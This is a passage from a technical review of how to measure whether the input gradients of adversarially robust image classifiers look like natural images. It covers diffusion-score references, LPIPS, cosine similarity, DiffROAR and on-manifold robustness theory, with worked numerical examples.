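The fall in similarity is more surprising than the rise, because it suggests that more robustness doesn't always improve the gradient. A network can be trained so hard for robustness that it stops responding to changes that matter for the class, and its gradient and accuracy both get worse. But the fall could also have a less interesting cause, which depends on the noise level of the reference.

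### How much of the similarity concerns the class

Perceptually aligned gradients, by definition, show structure related to the class. On CIFAR-10, however, the reference is the score of images in general, without class labels. Bayes' rule subtracts this term from the class-conditional score to get the gradient of the class's log-probability.

The choice of classifier gradient is also strange. Srinivas and colleagues use the gradient of the summed logits, and justify the sum as the counterpart of the marginal density, p(x). But under the energy-based reading of a classifier, the gradient of log p(x) is the sum of the logits' gradients, each weighted by the probability of its class. A plain sum gives a class with a probability of 0.1% as much weight as the predicted class.

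The shift objection also applies to the plain sum. Subtracting the average logit from every logit changes no probability, but the logits then add up to zero at every image, so their summed gradient is zero at every pixel. In the three-pixel example, the logits for "cat" and "dog" were z and 0, and their gradients add up to (3, −2, 1). Writing the logits as z/2 and −z/2 gives the same classifier, but the gradients then add up to (0, 0, 0). So the CIFAR-10 similarity measures a property that training happens to produce in the network and that the network's predictions do not determine.

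Srinivas and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with the predicted class's logit and a diffusion model trained with labels, and saw no qualitative difference. So the summing probably didn't produce the rise and fall. The result is weaker evidence that the similarity is specific to the class. If an image's class is still clear at the chosen noise level, its scores with and without the label are nearly the same, so a gradient that resembled natural images in general could do well against either.

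A more direct test would compare the gradient of the log-probability with the class-conditional score minus the unconditional score. The shift objection does not apply to this test. Srinivas and colleagues have already used the models it needs, CIFAR-10 diffusion models with and without labels, but the experience of Ganz and colleagues suggests that it would work only at medium noise levels.

### What the score of a clean photograph looks like

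Srinivas and colleagues do not describe adding noise to the image before denoising it, so x appears to be the clean photograph. A denoiser set to remove heavy noise will then remove real detail. The difference D(x, σ) − x is a smoothed copy of the photograph minus the photograph, which is close to what a simple edge detector computes.

One can calculate the effect exactly if the data are Gaussian. Suppose an image is the sum of coarse shading with variance 1 and fine texture with variance 0.01. The score of each component is minus its deviation from the mean, divided by its variance plus σ². Compared with the original image, the score therefore strengthens fine texture relative to coarse shading by a factor of (1 + σ²)/(0.01 + σ²):

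| Noise level σ | Fine texture relative to coarse shading |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 times as strong as in the image |
| 0.5 | 4.8 times |
| 1.2 | 1.7 times |
| Very large | The same as in the image |

At low noise, the finest detail dominates the score. As the noise grows, the score approaches a photographic negative of the difference between the image and the average image. Real images are not Gaussian and good denoisers are not linear, but Ohayon, Fiquet and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* that optimal denoisers are often close to linear near an image. So at least part of the reference picture may be a filtered copy of the input. A classifier's gradient could then resemble it by tracing the input's edges, whatever the classifier had learned about classes.

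### The peak may depend on the noise level

In the two-feature example from the previous section, the noise level of the reference decided which of two classifiers looked better aligned. With more classifiers, it also decides where the similarity peaks. The table takes classifiers that are optimal for four noise levels and gives the cosine similarity between their gradients and the optimal gradient at two reference levels:

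| Noise for which the classifier is optimal | Reference with σ = 0.2 | Reference with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.95 |

In each column, the similarity rises to a peak where the classifier's noise matches the reference's, then falls. The peak moves when σ changes, so it does not identify the classifier with the best gradient in any absolute sense.

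Something similar could happen with real networks. Stronger robust training generally removes sensitivity to fine detail, and at some strength the balance of fine and coarse structure in the gradient would match the balance in the reference. That alone could make the measured alignment rise and then fall. Comparing the same networks' gradients with the diffusion model's scores at five or six noise levels would test this. If the peak stayed at the same training strength, it would reflect something about the networks. If it moved with σ, much of it would come from the match in fine and coarse structure. Srinivas and colleagues report one noise level per dataset, so their results don't show where the peak would be at another level.

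Accuracy also drops sharply in the excessively robust networks, and a network that classifies badly plausibly has a poor gradient. This gives their explanation some support that does not depend on the reference. The claim that gradients eventually get worse is more trustworthy than the exact position of the peak.

Ohayon and colleagues avoid choosing a single noise level. They define the distance between two images by comparing the scores around them at many noise levels and summing the squared differences. The score captures different structure at different levels. Heavy noise merges two separate clusters of data into one, while under light noise the score mostly points to the nearer cluster. One could likewise average a classifier's similarity over noise levels, or plot it against noise level.

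### LPIPS outside the task it was made for

Zhang and colleagues calibrated LPIPS on a specific kind of judgement. They showed people a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph with two altered versions of it and asked which version was closer to the original. The alterations included blur, noise, compression, shifts of colour and the artefacts of small neural networks. Across six test sets, where guessing would score 50%, the agreement with human choices was:

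| Method | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|
| Another person | 73.9% |
| AlexNet activations, before fitting any weights | 68.9% |
| Euclidean distance between pixels | 63.2% |

This makes LPIPS a much better choice than pixel distance for comparing versions of a photograph. But a gradient and a score are not versions of one photograph, and nobody in that study judged pictures like them. Zhang and colleagues also used small patches to limit the influence of what a picture depicts. LPIPS may therefore detect similar edges and textures in similar places in two maps, but it gives little reason to conclude that a person would recognise a frog in either.

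The standard AlexNet reduces a 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 image to a single position by its third layer. Unless one enlarges the maps first, three of the five layers compare only one list of activations for the whole image, which gives no information about where things are.

Smoothness might also explain part of the rise. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, spatially correlated noise counted as a smaller change under a distance based on network activations than under SSIM, an older formula for comparing images. An ordinary network's gradient varies sharply from pixel to pixel, and robust training makes it smoother. That change in texture could improve the LPIPS score even if the gradient didn't depict the object any better.

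### Diffusion models and human judgements of naturalness

Using a diffusion model as the reference assumes that what the model has learned about images resembles what people perceive. Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, tested a version of this assumption on 25 image and video generators. Fukiage added noise to each image and measured the model's error in predicting the noise or the clean image, averaged over many noise levels and 20 random draws. This loss roughly measures how improbable an image is under the model, and it is closely related to the score because both come from the same denoising prediction.

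Human observers rated images on a five-point scale from "very unnatural" to "natural". The images came in two sets of pairs, with an original and a modified version in each pair. For the first set, Fukiage flipped the eyes and mouths of 140 faces and showed the faces both upright and upside down, which gave 280 pairs. People find such a face grotesque when it is upright but hardly notice the change when it is upside down. The second set had 288 pairs of computer-rendered scenes, with inconsistent shadows, reflections or light directions in the modified versions.

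Fukiage found that the loss on a single image said little about its naturalness. The median correlations with human ratings ranged from −0.20 to 0.24. The content and complexity of the scene dominated the loss, and removing a shadow could even lower it although the scene became physically wrong. The difference in loss between the two versions of an image did much better:

| Correlation with human ratings of the pairs | Faces | Scenes |
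|---|---|---|
| Loss difference, median of 25 generators | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Loss difference, best generator | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Median of five standard image-comparison metrics, including LPIPS | 0.10 | 0.25 |

So generative models learn something close to human perception, but it appears when one holds the content fixed and looks at a change. Srinivas and colleagues use the model's output for one image at a time. Fukiage's result suggests that much of that output reflects the particular image's content, which fits the Gaussian calculation above. The low figures for LPIPS and similar metrics are less of a problem, because these metrics measure how much an image has changed, not whether it has become less natural.

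The evidence is indirect, however. Fukiage measured the size of a prediction error, whereas Srinivas and colleagues use the score as a picture. No observer rated a score or a gradient. The 25 models also did not include the EDM models, and the choice of model matters. On faces, Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used text-to-image model, reached a correlation of 0.83, while the best of a group of generators trained only on ImageNet reached 0.58. People and models also disagreed systematically in some cases, such as reflections of a slightly wrong colour, which observers strongly disliked but to which the generators responded weakly.

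Fukiage's results give some support for using a noisy reference. Agreement with human ratings peaked at a higher noise level than the model's overall sensitivity to the changes in 20 of 25 models on faces and in all 25 on scenes. At low noise, the models responded strongly to fine details that mattered less to people. But the gap between the two peaks was about 14% of the noise schedule on faces and 44% on scenes, so a level that suits one kind of judgement may not suit another.

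Ohayon and colleagues report more encouraging results for the score itself. They trained a denoiser on ImageNet without human labels, and their score-based distance predicted how similar people find two images as well as, or better than, leading metrics trained on human judgements. Like Fukiage's measure, theirs compares a model's behaviour at two related images instead of using its output at one.

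### Other references and other comparisons

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2023), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient Based Explanations*, also used generative models as the reference, but chose variational autoencoders, which compress an image to a short code and rebuild it from the code. Small changes to the code move the rebuilt image in a limited set of directions, which estimate the tangent space of the data manifold (the directions that stay on it). The researchers measured how much of each gradient or other explanation map lies in that space. On handwritten characters, CIFAR-10 and two kinds of medical image, maps that lay more within the space tended to look more perceptually aligned. This comparison doesn't require LPIPS or converting the maps to images, but it depends on how well the autoencoder has learned the manifold. It also can't distinguish two gradients that lie in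 the tangent space but point in different directions.

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) applied a similar measure to 48 classifiers to study model inversion, in which an attacker uses a classifier's gradients to reconstruct images like those it was trained on. More robust classifiers generally had more recognisable gradients and leaked more. A score for how well the loss gradient aligned with an image generator's manifold predicted leakage poorly. The fit, where 1 is perfect, was 0.24 on the classifiers used to build the prediction and 0.09 on the test set. Robustness predicted leakage much better. At least for predicting leakage, then, alignment with a generator's manifold seems to miss much of what changes in a network when it becomes robust.

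*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compares internal representations instead of gradients. On CIFAR-10, the activations of more robust published classifiers were more similar to those of an EDM diffusion model. But these classifiers were often also more accurate on ordinary images. The paper acknowledges that this could explain the trend, so it adds a comparison with the representations of an ordinary, non-robust classifier. The same concern applies to comparisons of gradient similarity across published networks. It applies less to the rising part of the curve on CIFAR-10, where Srinivas and colleagues varied the strength of training within a single design.

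### Controls that would settle more

Srinivas and colleagues describe no baseline for their similarity values, so it's hard to tell how much of a high value is due to the classifier. Several inexpensive controls would help:

- **Random maps.** Plain noise would show what similarity a meaningless map gets. Noise blurred to be as smooth as a robust gradient would show how much of the rise comes from smoothness alone.
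- **The input image and its edges.** If the photograph, its negative or an edge map scored as high as a robust gradient, the similarity would not be evidence that the classifier had learned anything like the score.
- **The score of a different image.** Pairing each gradient with the score of another image of the same class would separate resemblance to this image from resemblance to scores in general.
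- **A second diffusion model.** The similarity between the scores of two independently trained models would give a realistic ceiling. Repeating the experiment with the second model would show whether the ranking of classifiers depends on the first.

The swap between CIFAR-10 models with and without class labels comes closest to the last of these. Both are EDM models trained on the same images, so they probably share many errors.

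The edge control should take priority. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that training a classifier's gradients to match the edges of its input makes the classifier considerably more robust on ImageNet, so a robust network's gradient could resemble a diffusion model's score simply because both follow edges.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) makes a related measurement. It takes the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class and computes how closely the main directions in which they vary line up with those of natural images. Even for robust networks, the alignment stayed close to the value for randomly chosen directions, though it increased very slightly with robust accuracy. Without that random baseline, the increase might have looked like a modest success for robust training.

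## Other measures of alignment and what each captures

If a gradient resembles a diffusion model's score mostly because both align with the image, one could compare the gradient with the image directly. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison four years before Srinivas and colleagues used diffusion models. Other researchers have compared the gradient with the change that would turn the image into one of another class, classified the gradient maps, or retrained networks on the pixels that the gradient ranks highest. Which of two gradients is better aligned can depend on the measure used.

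### Similarity to the image

Etmann and colleagues define alignment as

alignment = |⟨x, g⟩| / ‖g‖,

where x is the image, g is the gradient of the predicted class's logit, and ⟨x, g⟩ multiplies the two pixel by pixel and adds up the products. This equals the length of x times the absolute cosine of the angle between x and g. A high value means that the gradient looks like the image or like its photographic negative.

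This formula for alignment was chosen because, for the simplest linear classifier, it equals the distance from the image to the decision boundary. Suppose the classifier computes ⟨x, z⟩ for an image x and fixed weights z, and answers according to the sign. Changing the image by e changes the output by ⟨e, z⟩. For a change of a given length, the effect is largest when e points along z or directly against it, and its size is then ‖e‖‖z‖. The answer flips once this reaches |⟨x, z⟩|, so the smallest successful attack has length |⟨x, z⟩| / ‖z‖. Because the weights z are also the gradient, this length is the alignment, and a robust prediction therefore requires a gradient that resembles the image.

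Alignment and distance to the boundary are no longer equal when the classifier has a constant term. The three-pixel classifier from the first section computes 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 1, and the image (0.60, 0.50, 0.40) is 0.05 from its boundary. The alignment is 1.2/3.74 = 0.32, six times as large, because the formula leaves out the −1. Rescaling the pixel values to run from −1 to 1 removes the constant in this case. The classifier becomes 1.5x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃, and both alignment and distance are 0.107, which is the old distance in the new units. Alignment therefore depends on the image's encoding, as Etmann and colleagues point out.

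Deep networks have many constant terms. For a network built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, Etmann and colleagues proved that each logit splits into

logit i = ⟨x, gradient of logit i⟩ + βᵢ,

where βᵢ collects the contributions of all the constants. It stays fixed within the region around x where the network is linear. They estimate the distance to the boundary by treating the network as linear, which gives the smallest value, over all rival classes j, of

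(logit of predicted class − logit j) / ‖gradient of that difference‖.

This estimate is at most the sum of three terms: the alignment, a term that grows with the angle between the predicted class's gradient and the gradient of the difference, and a term for the constants. A large estimate therefore means that at least one of these terms is large, but not necessarily the alignment. The angle term reflects the shift objection, which applies here because the alignment uses a single logit's gradient. Etmann and colleagues also define a version that avoids this problem by using the difference between the predicted class's logit and its nearest rival's.

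The relation between alignment and robustness was tested on networks trained with different strengths of gradient-norm regularization. Sixteen were trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and the others were versions of a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on ImageNet. Each network was attacked on 1,000 images. Median alignment rose with median robustness on both datasets, although on MNIST it levelled off among the most robust networks. For individual images, the relation held on MNIST but not on ImageNet, where the plot for a single network showed no visible correlation.

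On ImageNet, the medians rose together, but the signed alignments centred on about zero, so gradients resembled the photograph about as often as its negative. The median of the absolute values therefore measures how widely the alignments spread, which can grow without more robust images having higher alignment. The linear estimate of the distance correlated closely with the distances found by a strong attack, so it wasn't the problem. Etmann and colleagues point instead to the constant terms and the angle between gradients. As regularization got stronger on ImageNet, the share of the upper bound due to alignment between the image and the logit difference rose from below 0.55 to almost 0.85, which they take as a sign that the networks became more nearly linear. On MNIST, the linear part dominated until the median robustness reached about 2.4, then fell quickly at about the point where alignment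 stopped rising.

Alignment is better suited to comparing networks than to judging the prediction on one image. It also doesn't measure whether the gradient picks out the features that identify the class, because a gradient that copied the whole photograph, background included, would get the highest possible value. On MNIST, black pixels have the value zero, so the gradient at those pixels affects alignment only by adding to the length of the whole gradient, even where a missing stroke identifies the digit.

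### The direction of the smallest class change

Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2020), in *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training*, objected that a good explanation should not highlight the entire image. The lower halves of a 3 and a 5 are nearly the same, for example, so a gradient that distinguishes the digits should be concentrated in the upper half. Their measure is the cosine similarity

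⟨Δx, gradient of the loss⟩ / (‖Δx‖ · ‖gradient of the loss‖),

where Δx is the smallest change that turns x into a possible image of the other class. A value of 1 means that raising the loss changes the image directly towards that class. The cosine keeps its sign, so a gradient pointing the wrong way gets a negative value.

This measure also has an exact link to robustness in a linear classifier. If the classifier correctly labels one image from each class, the distances from the two images to the boundary add up to the distance between the images times the cosine. The constant term cancels because only the difference between the images enters the calculation.

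A four-pixel example shows how the two measures can rank the same gradients in opposite orders. Let the upper two pixels be lit on the left for a 5 and on the right for a 3, and let the lower two be lit for both. The 5 is then (1, 0, 1, 1), the 3 is (0, 1, 1, 1), and Δx for the 5 is (−1, 1, 0, 0). Two linear classifiers label both digits correctly:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
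| Logit for "5" (the logit for "3" is 0) | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₃ + x₄ − 2.5 |
| Gradient of that logit | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 1) |
| Alignment with the image of the 5 | 0.71 | 1.73 |
| Cosine between the loss gradient and Δx | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Distance from the 5 to the boundary | 0.71 | 0.29 |

Classifier B's gradient is identical to the image, so it has the highest alignment that Etmann's formula allows. But two of its three non-zero weights fall on pixels that are the same in both digits, and B is less than half as robust as classifier A. The cosine with Δx ranks the two classifiers correctly here because its link to robustness holds despite the constant term.

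Δx is unknown for real images, so Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues estimate it with a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator takes an image and outputs a change to it. The discriminator is trained to tell the two classes apart, even when images have been altered. The generator is trained to make small changes that lead the discriminator to assign the image to the other class. On two synthetic datasets where the true Δx is known, the estimates had average cosine similarities of 0.874 and 0.893 with it, so even a gradient perfectly aligned with the true Δx would typically score below 1 against the estimate.

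One synthetic dataset consists of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1.0 and 1.3. The theory predicts that robustness there equals 0.15 times the cosine, and the measured ratios were between 0.148 and 0.151. The agreement was looser on images of large and small squares and on MNIST 3s and 5s. The table gives the L-infinity budget at which PGD brought accuracy down to 50%, with pixel values between −1 and 1, and divides Etmann's alignment by the length of the image so that it also runs from 0 to 1:

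| Dataset | Training | Budget at 50% accuracy | Cosine with Δx | Cosine with the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Ordinary | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| Squares | Penalty for low cosine with Δx | 0.435 | 0.926 | 0.357 |
| Squares | Adversarial | 0.501 | 0.222 | 0.151 |
| MNIST 3 and 5 | Ordinary | 0.198 | 0.171 | 0.013 |
| MNIST 3 and 5 | Penalty for low cosine with Δx | 0.357 | 0.678 | 0.196 |
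| MNIST 3 and 5 | Adversarial | 0.547 | 0.345 | 0.040 |

On both datasets, the best-aligned network was not the most robust under this attack, and the same was true on a set of chest X-rays. In each case, the best-aligned network had been trained to raise the measure itself. Between the ordinary and adversarially trained networks, the more robust one had the higher cosine on all four datasets. The measure therefore seems more informative for networks that were not trained to raise it. The robustness ranking also depends on the attack. On the squares, the gradient-free Square Attack reduced the adversarially trained network to 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.337 but needed 0.405 for the penalised one, making the penalised network the more robust of the two, the reverse of their order under the earlier attack.

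The cosine ignores the gradient's length, so two classifiers with the same cosine can still differ in how fast their outputs change. The method also handles only two classes, and its result depends on how well the generator models images of the other class.

### Classifying the gradient maps

Liu and JaJa (2018), in *Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, used a second network in place of a person to test whether gradient maps are recognisable as the objects they depict. They trained this network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, where it reached 88.79% test accuracy, and then gave it loss-gradient maps from two robust classifiers.

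One classifier used standard adversarial training. The other, which was more robust, added an attention module, which gives some parts of the image more weight, and a penalty that keeps the network's internal features similar for clean and attacked images. The second network, which was trained on photographs, identified the class from 26.78% of the standard classifier's test-set maps and 30.32% of the more robust one's. Without clipping of extreme values, the figures were 28.72% and 31.59%. Guessing would give 10%, so the maps contain a little that this network can recognise.

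A difference of three or four percentage points between two classifiers is weak evidence of a general relation with robustness. Liu and JaJa also did not report the result for an ordinary classifier's maps, so it is unclear how much of the 27% to 32% comes from robust training. A low value is hard to interpret because the second network was not trained on gradient maps. It could fail on a clear outline just because the colours are unlike those of a photograph.

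High values are ambiguous too. A gradient that copied its input would be classified almost as accurately as the photographs, whether or not the original classifier used the object. And because computing the loss gradient requires the correct label, the gradient can contain information about the class that the original classifier did not extract from the image.

### Retraining on the pixels that the gradient selects

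Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, asked whether the pixels with the largest gradients are the useful ones, whatever the map looks like. They rank the pixels of each image by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit. They then make two copies of the dataset, one that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image and one that keeps only the bottom k%, with the other pixels set to zero. They train a new network on each copy and compute

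DiffROAR(k) = test accuracy with the top k% − test accuracy with the bottom k%.

A positive value means the gradient ranks informative pixels higher, and a random ranking gives zero on average. The retraining matters because a network that has never seen mostly blank images might fail on them for that reason alone.

For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, DiffROAR was negative whenever k was below 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients predicted the class better than those with the largest. For simpler fully connected networks, it was positive on photographed house numbers and close to that of a random ranking on pictures of clothing. For adversarially trained networks, it was positive on all four datasets, and larger training budgets raised it further.

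To find out why ordinary gradients fail, Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew which pixels were useful. Each image contains a handwritten 0 or 1 and an uninformative square pattern, one above the other in random order. Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern hardly changed their predictions. Yet the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both the pattern and the digit, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the ordinary networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit.

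Shah and colleagues use the term feature leakage for cases where the gradient at one image also marks places where the useful feature appears in other images. They proved that it can occur in an idealised, infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. If the informative block can appear in any of several positions, there is an optimal classifier whose gradient is equally large in all of them and zero in positions that never hold the block.

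Even with leakage, the gradient correctly measures the model's sensitivity, since drawing part of a digit over the pattern could well change the prediction. It misleads readers who take it as a map of the pixels that led to the prediction. Shah and colleagues accept that leakage seems natural in hindsight, but warn that a user could easily take the pattern to be relevant.

DiffROAR assumes that the retrained networks learn the same features as the original one, which Shah and colleagues call its major limitation. If every pixel alone revealed the class, all rankings would do equally well. The retrained network also receives the positions of the kept pixels, so a frog-shaped mask could reveal the class even if the pixel values did not.

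The test also ignores the sign of the gradient, so a gradient and its negative score the same. When Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by signed values instead, neither ordinary nor robust networks passed. So DiffROAR supports the claim that robust networks' gradients identify which pixels matter, but not the stronger claim that they show how those pixels should change.

### Where cosine similarity misleads

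Cosine similarity is a natural way to compare a gradient with another gradient or a reference because it ignores their overall size. It can mislead when a few pixels have large gradients and most have gradients near zero. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that the gradient values of robust ImageNet classifiers were much more concentrated around zero than those of ordinary ones. They argue that cosine similarity wrongly treats pixels with near-zero gradients as active.

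Cosine similarity can understate how well two gradients agree. Suppose two classifiers' gradients for a 224-by-224 colour image agree perfectly on 1% of the 150,528 values, where both have size 1, and have size 0.1 and unrelated signs everywhere else. There are so many small values that they make up half of each gradient's squared length, so the cosine similarity is about 0.5, although the gradients agree wherever they are large. The measure can also overstate agreement, because a single shared value 400 times as large as the rest would give a cosine similarity of about 0.5 even if the gradients had nothing else in common.

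Wang and colleagues compared the input gradients of pairs of classifiers. They replaced each gradient value with +1 or −1 according to its sign, or with 0 if its magnitude was at most 0.00001, then took the cosine similarity of the two resulting maps. They tested four ordinary and four robust classifiers with different architectures on 100 images. The similarity was near zero for every pair that included an ordinary classifier, but consistently positive between robust ones.

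The similarity now depends heavily on the threshold. In the example above, a threshold of 0.5 removes the small values and raises the similarity from 0.5 to 1. A threshold of 0.05 keeps them all and gives them the same weight as the large ones, so the similarity drops to 0.01. A fixed threshold also makes the similarity depend on the gradient's size again, which the cosine was meant to prevent. Loss gradients shrink as confidence grows, so some pixels can fall below the threshold even when the pattern stays the same.

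How unevenly the gradient is spread depends on the type of robust training. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, measured this with Hoyer sparsity, which ignores overall scale and ranges from 0 when all values have the same size to 1 when only one is non-zero. Sparsity rose with the training budget for L-infinity adversarial training, but L2 adversarial training did not increase it. Sparsity may therefore explain part of the difference in cosine between classifiers trained with different norms.

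*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports the cosine between a classifier's gradients at successive steps of a PGD attack, rather than between a gradient and the image or class. At the first step, it averaged 0.758 for a network trained with a budget of 0.1 and 0.198 for one trained with 0.2. Under attack with a budget of 0.2, their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%, so the network with much less consistent gradients was far more robust. Consistent gradients make an attacker's path easier to follow, and there is no reason to expect them to accompany robustness as recognisable gradients do.

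Some methods do not rely only on comparing raw values. Chan and colleagues train one network's gradients to resemble another's, using a squared-difference penalty and a discriminator that learns to tell the two sets of gradient maps apart. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with the one behind the three-valued maps, reduces both the image and the gradient to black-and-white edge maps and measures how well they match. Across 38 models, including some that also process text, this method put 83.72% of comparable pairs in the same order as standard attacks did, where guessing would give 50%. Its agreement with the attacks fell substantially when the gradient values were shuffled into different positions, so their layout matters as well as their distribution.

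### The measures compared

The table below also includes the previous section's measure, the LPIPS similarity between input gradients and a diffusion model's score. The table's third property is whether a measure tests that the classifier relies on the highlighted pixels. Faithfulness to the classifier's local sensitivity would not distinguish the measures, since every exact gradient has it. None of the studies behind these measures had people judge gradient maps. Comparing gradients with maps of the regions that people consider important would test human agreement more directly.

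| Measure | Resemblance to the image | Class-specific content | Faithfulness to what the model uses | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the image | Yes, in either sign | No | No | Not tested |
| Cosine with the smallest class change | No | Yes, for two classes | No | Not tested |
| Classification of gradient maps | Partly: a copy of the image would do well | Partly: the class must be recognisable | No | Not tested |
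| DiffROAR | No | Partly: location but not sign | Partly: assumes that retrained networks use the same features | Not tested |
| Match between edge maps | Yes, edges only | No | No | Not tested |
| LPIPS similarity to the score | Partly, through shared edges | Weak evidence | No | Tested for altered photographs, not gradients |

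## Why robust training gives gradients visible structure

The measures in the previous section often rank individual networks differently, but most of them place robust networks above ordinary ones. This is puzzling, because robust training contains no information about what images look like. An L2 attacker may move in any direction in pixel space, and a penalty on the length of the gradient treats all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues attribute the structure to the images themselves. They argue that robust training mainly removes a network's sensitivity to changes that lead away from natural images, so the remaining gradient follows the structure of the image.

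### Two definitions that coincide

At an image x on the data manifold, small changes divide into those along the manifold, which lead to other natural images, and those at right angles to it, which do not. Any noise vector u is the sum of an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part, and so is any gradient. For a single classifier output f, Srinivas and colleagues define two quantities. Relative off-manifold robustness compares changes in the output:

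ρ₁ = average of ( f(x + off-manifold part of u) − f(x) )² / average of ( f(x + u) − f(x) )².

On-manifold gradient alignment compares lengths:

ρ₂ = ‖off-manifold part of the gradient‖² / ‖gradient‖².

Lower values are better in both cases. Their first theorem states that ρ₁ and ρ₂ are equal for Gaussian noise as its standard deviation σ goes to zero.

The proof uses a first-order Taylor expansion. For small noise u, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately the dot product of the gradient and u. If the noise has variance σ² in every pixel, the average square of this product is σ² times the squared length of the gradient. For off-manifold noise, only the off-manifold part of the gradient contributes, so the average is σ² times the squared length of that part. Dividing one average by the other cancels σ² and leaves ρ₂.

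For example, suppose an image has two pixels, the manifold direction is the first axis, and the gradient is (3, 4). Noise (u₁, u₂) changes the output by 3u₁ + 4u₂, which has an average square of 25σ². The off-manifold part of the noise changes the output by 4u₂, which has an average square of 16σ², so ρ₁ = 16/25. The off-manifold part of the gradient is (0, 4). Its squared length is 16, and the whole gradient's is 25, so ρ₂ = 16/25 too.

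This geometric fact would hold for any subspace in place of the manifold. It turns a question about how gradients look into one about sensitivity, which is easier to reason about. But it doesn't explain why any network should have a low ρ.

The result is also local. Suppose the output near some image changes by 3u₁ + 10u₂², where u₁ is movement along the manifold and u₂ is movement off it. The gradient at the image is (3, 0), perfectly aligned with the manifold. Off-manifold noise accounts for 0.3% of the average squared change when σ = 0.01, but 97% when σ = 1. Srinivas and colleagues expect the result to extend to larger noise if the manifold is nearly flat, but the classifier must also be nearly linear.

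Finally, both quantities ignore the gradient's length, as cosine similarity does, so a low ρ does not by itself imply adversarial robustness.

### Signal and distractor

A gradient can lie along the manifold and still be irrelevant to the class. Bordt and colleagues point out that even a random vector from the tangent space looks structured, because it describes some plausible change to the image. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which does not. In photographs of cats and dogs against unrelated backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. Formally, the signal is the smallest set of pixels such that the remaining pixels have the same distribution for every class. The signal manifold is the part of the data's structure that belongs to those pixels.

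They prove in their second theorem that the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier lies on the signal manifold. The proof uses the earlier formula for this gradient in terms of the class scores. Each class score lies along the data manifold, so the gradient does too. At the distractor pixels, the class scores are identical and cancel.

The last step needs the distractor to add no information about the class once the signal is known, which is a stronger condition than the definition provides. The theorem holds under this condition, but shared lighting in real photographs can break it. Suppose an image has two pixels, an object pixel equal to y + n + e and a background pixel equal to n, where y is the class (+1 or −1), n is the lighting, and e is noise. Both n and e are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The background pixel is the distractor because it contains no information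 about the class on its own. But the optimal classifier subtracts it from the object pixel to correct for the lighting, so the gradient of its log-odds is (2, −2). Ignoring the background would reduce accuracy from 84% to 76%.

Some datasets have no useful division of this kind. Srinivas and colleagues note that ordinary MNIST has no distractor, since the whole digit matters and the background is empty. In datasets with many diverse classes, almost any background correlates with some class, so even an optimal gradient might highlight the entire image.

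They then propose that gradients look perceptually aligned if and only if they lie on the signal manifold. A user study by Bordt and colleagues supports part of this. Participants saw pairs of maps made from gradients and related methods on MNIST-like digits, and chose which looked more structured. They chose the map with the larger share in the tangent space of the data manifold 315 times out of 600 and the other map 143 times. The proposal concerns the signal manifold, though, and a map can look structured without showing what distinguishes the class.

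### Why a direction-blind penalty acts mostly off the manifold

A classifier can be accurate without having aligned gradients. Bordt and colleagues proved that a classifier with no test errors can have gradients that lie in the tangent space for about half of all inputs and at right angles to it for the other half. Srinivas and colleagues give two arguments for why adding a robustness penalty changes this.

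The squared length of the gradient is the sum of an on-manifold term and an off-manifold term. The training images lie on the manifold, so the network's output has to change along it to classify them. Reducing the on-manifold term therefore conflicts with the classification loss, but the off-manifold term can be reduced without raising that loss.

A linear model with two inputs shows the effect. Let every training input lie on the first axis, with an average squared value of 1, and let the correct output be three times the input. For a model with gradient (g₁, g₂), the squared error plus a gradient penalty of strength λ is

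(g₁ − 3)² + λ(g₁² + g₂²).

Starting from (3, 4), 1,000 steps of gradient descent with step size 0.01 give:

| Penalty λ | On-manifold part g₁ | Off-manifold part g₂ | Off-manifold share ρ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 64% |
| 0.01 | 2.97 | 3.27 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 2.73 | 0.54 | 4% |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0% |

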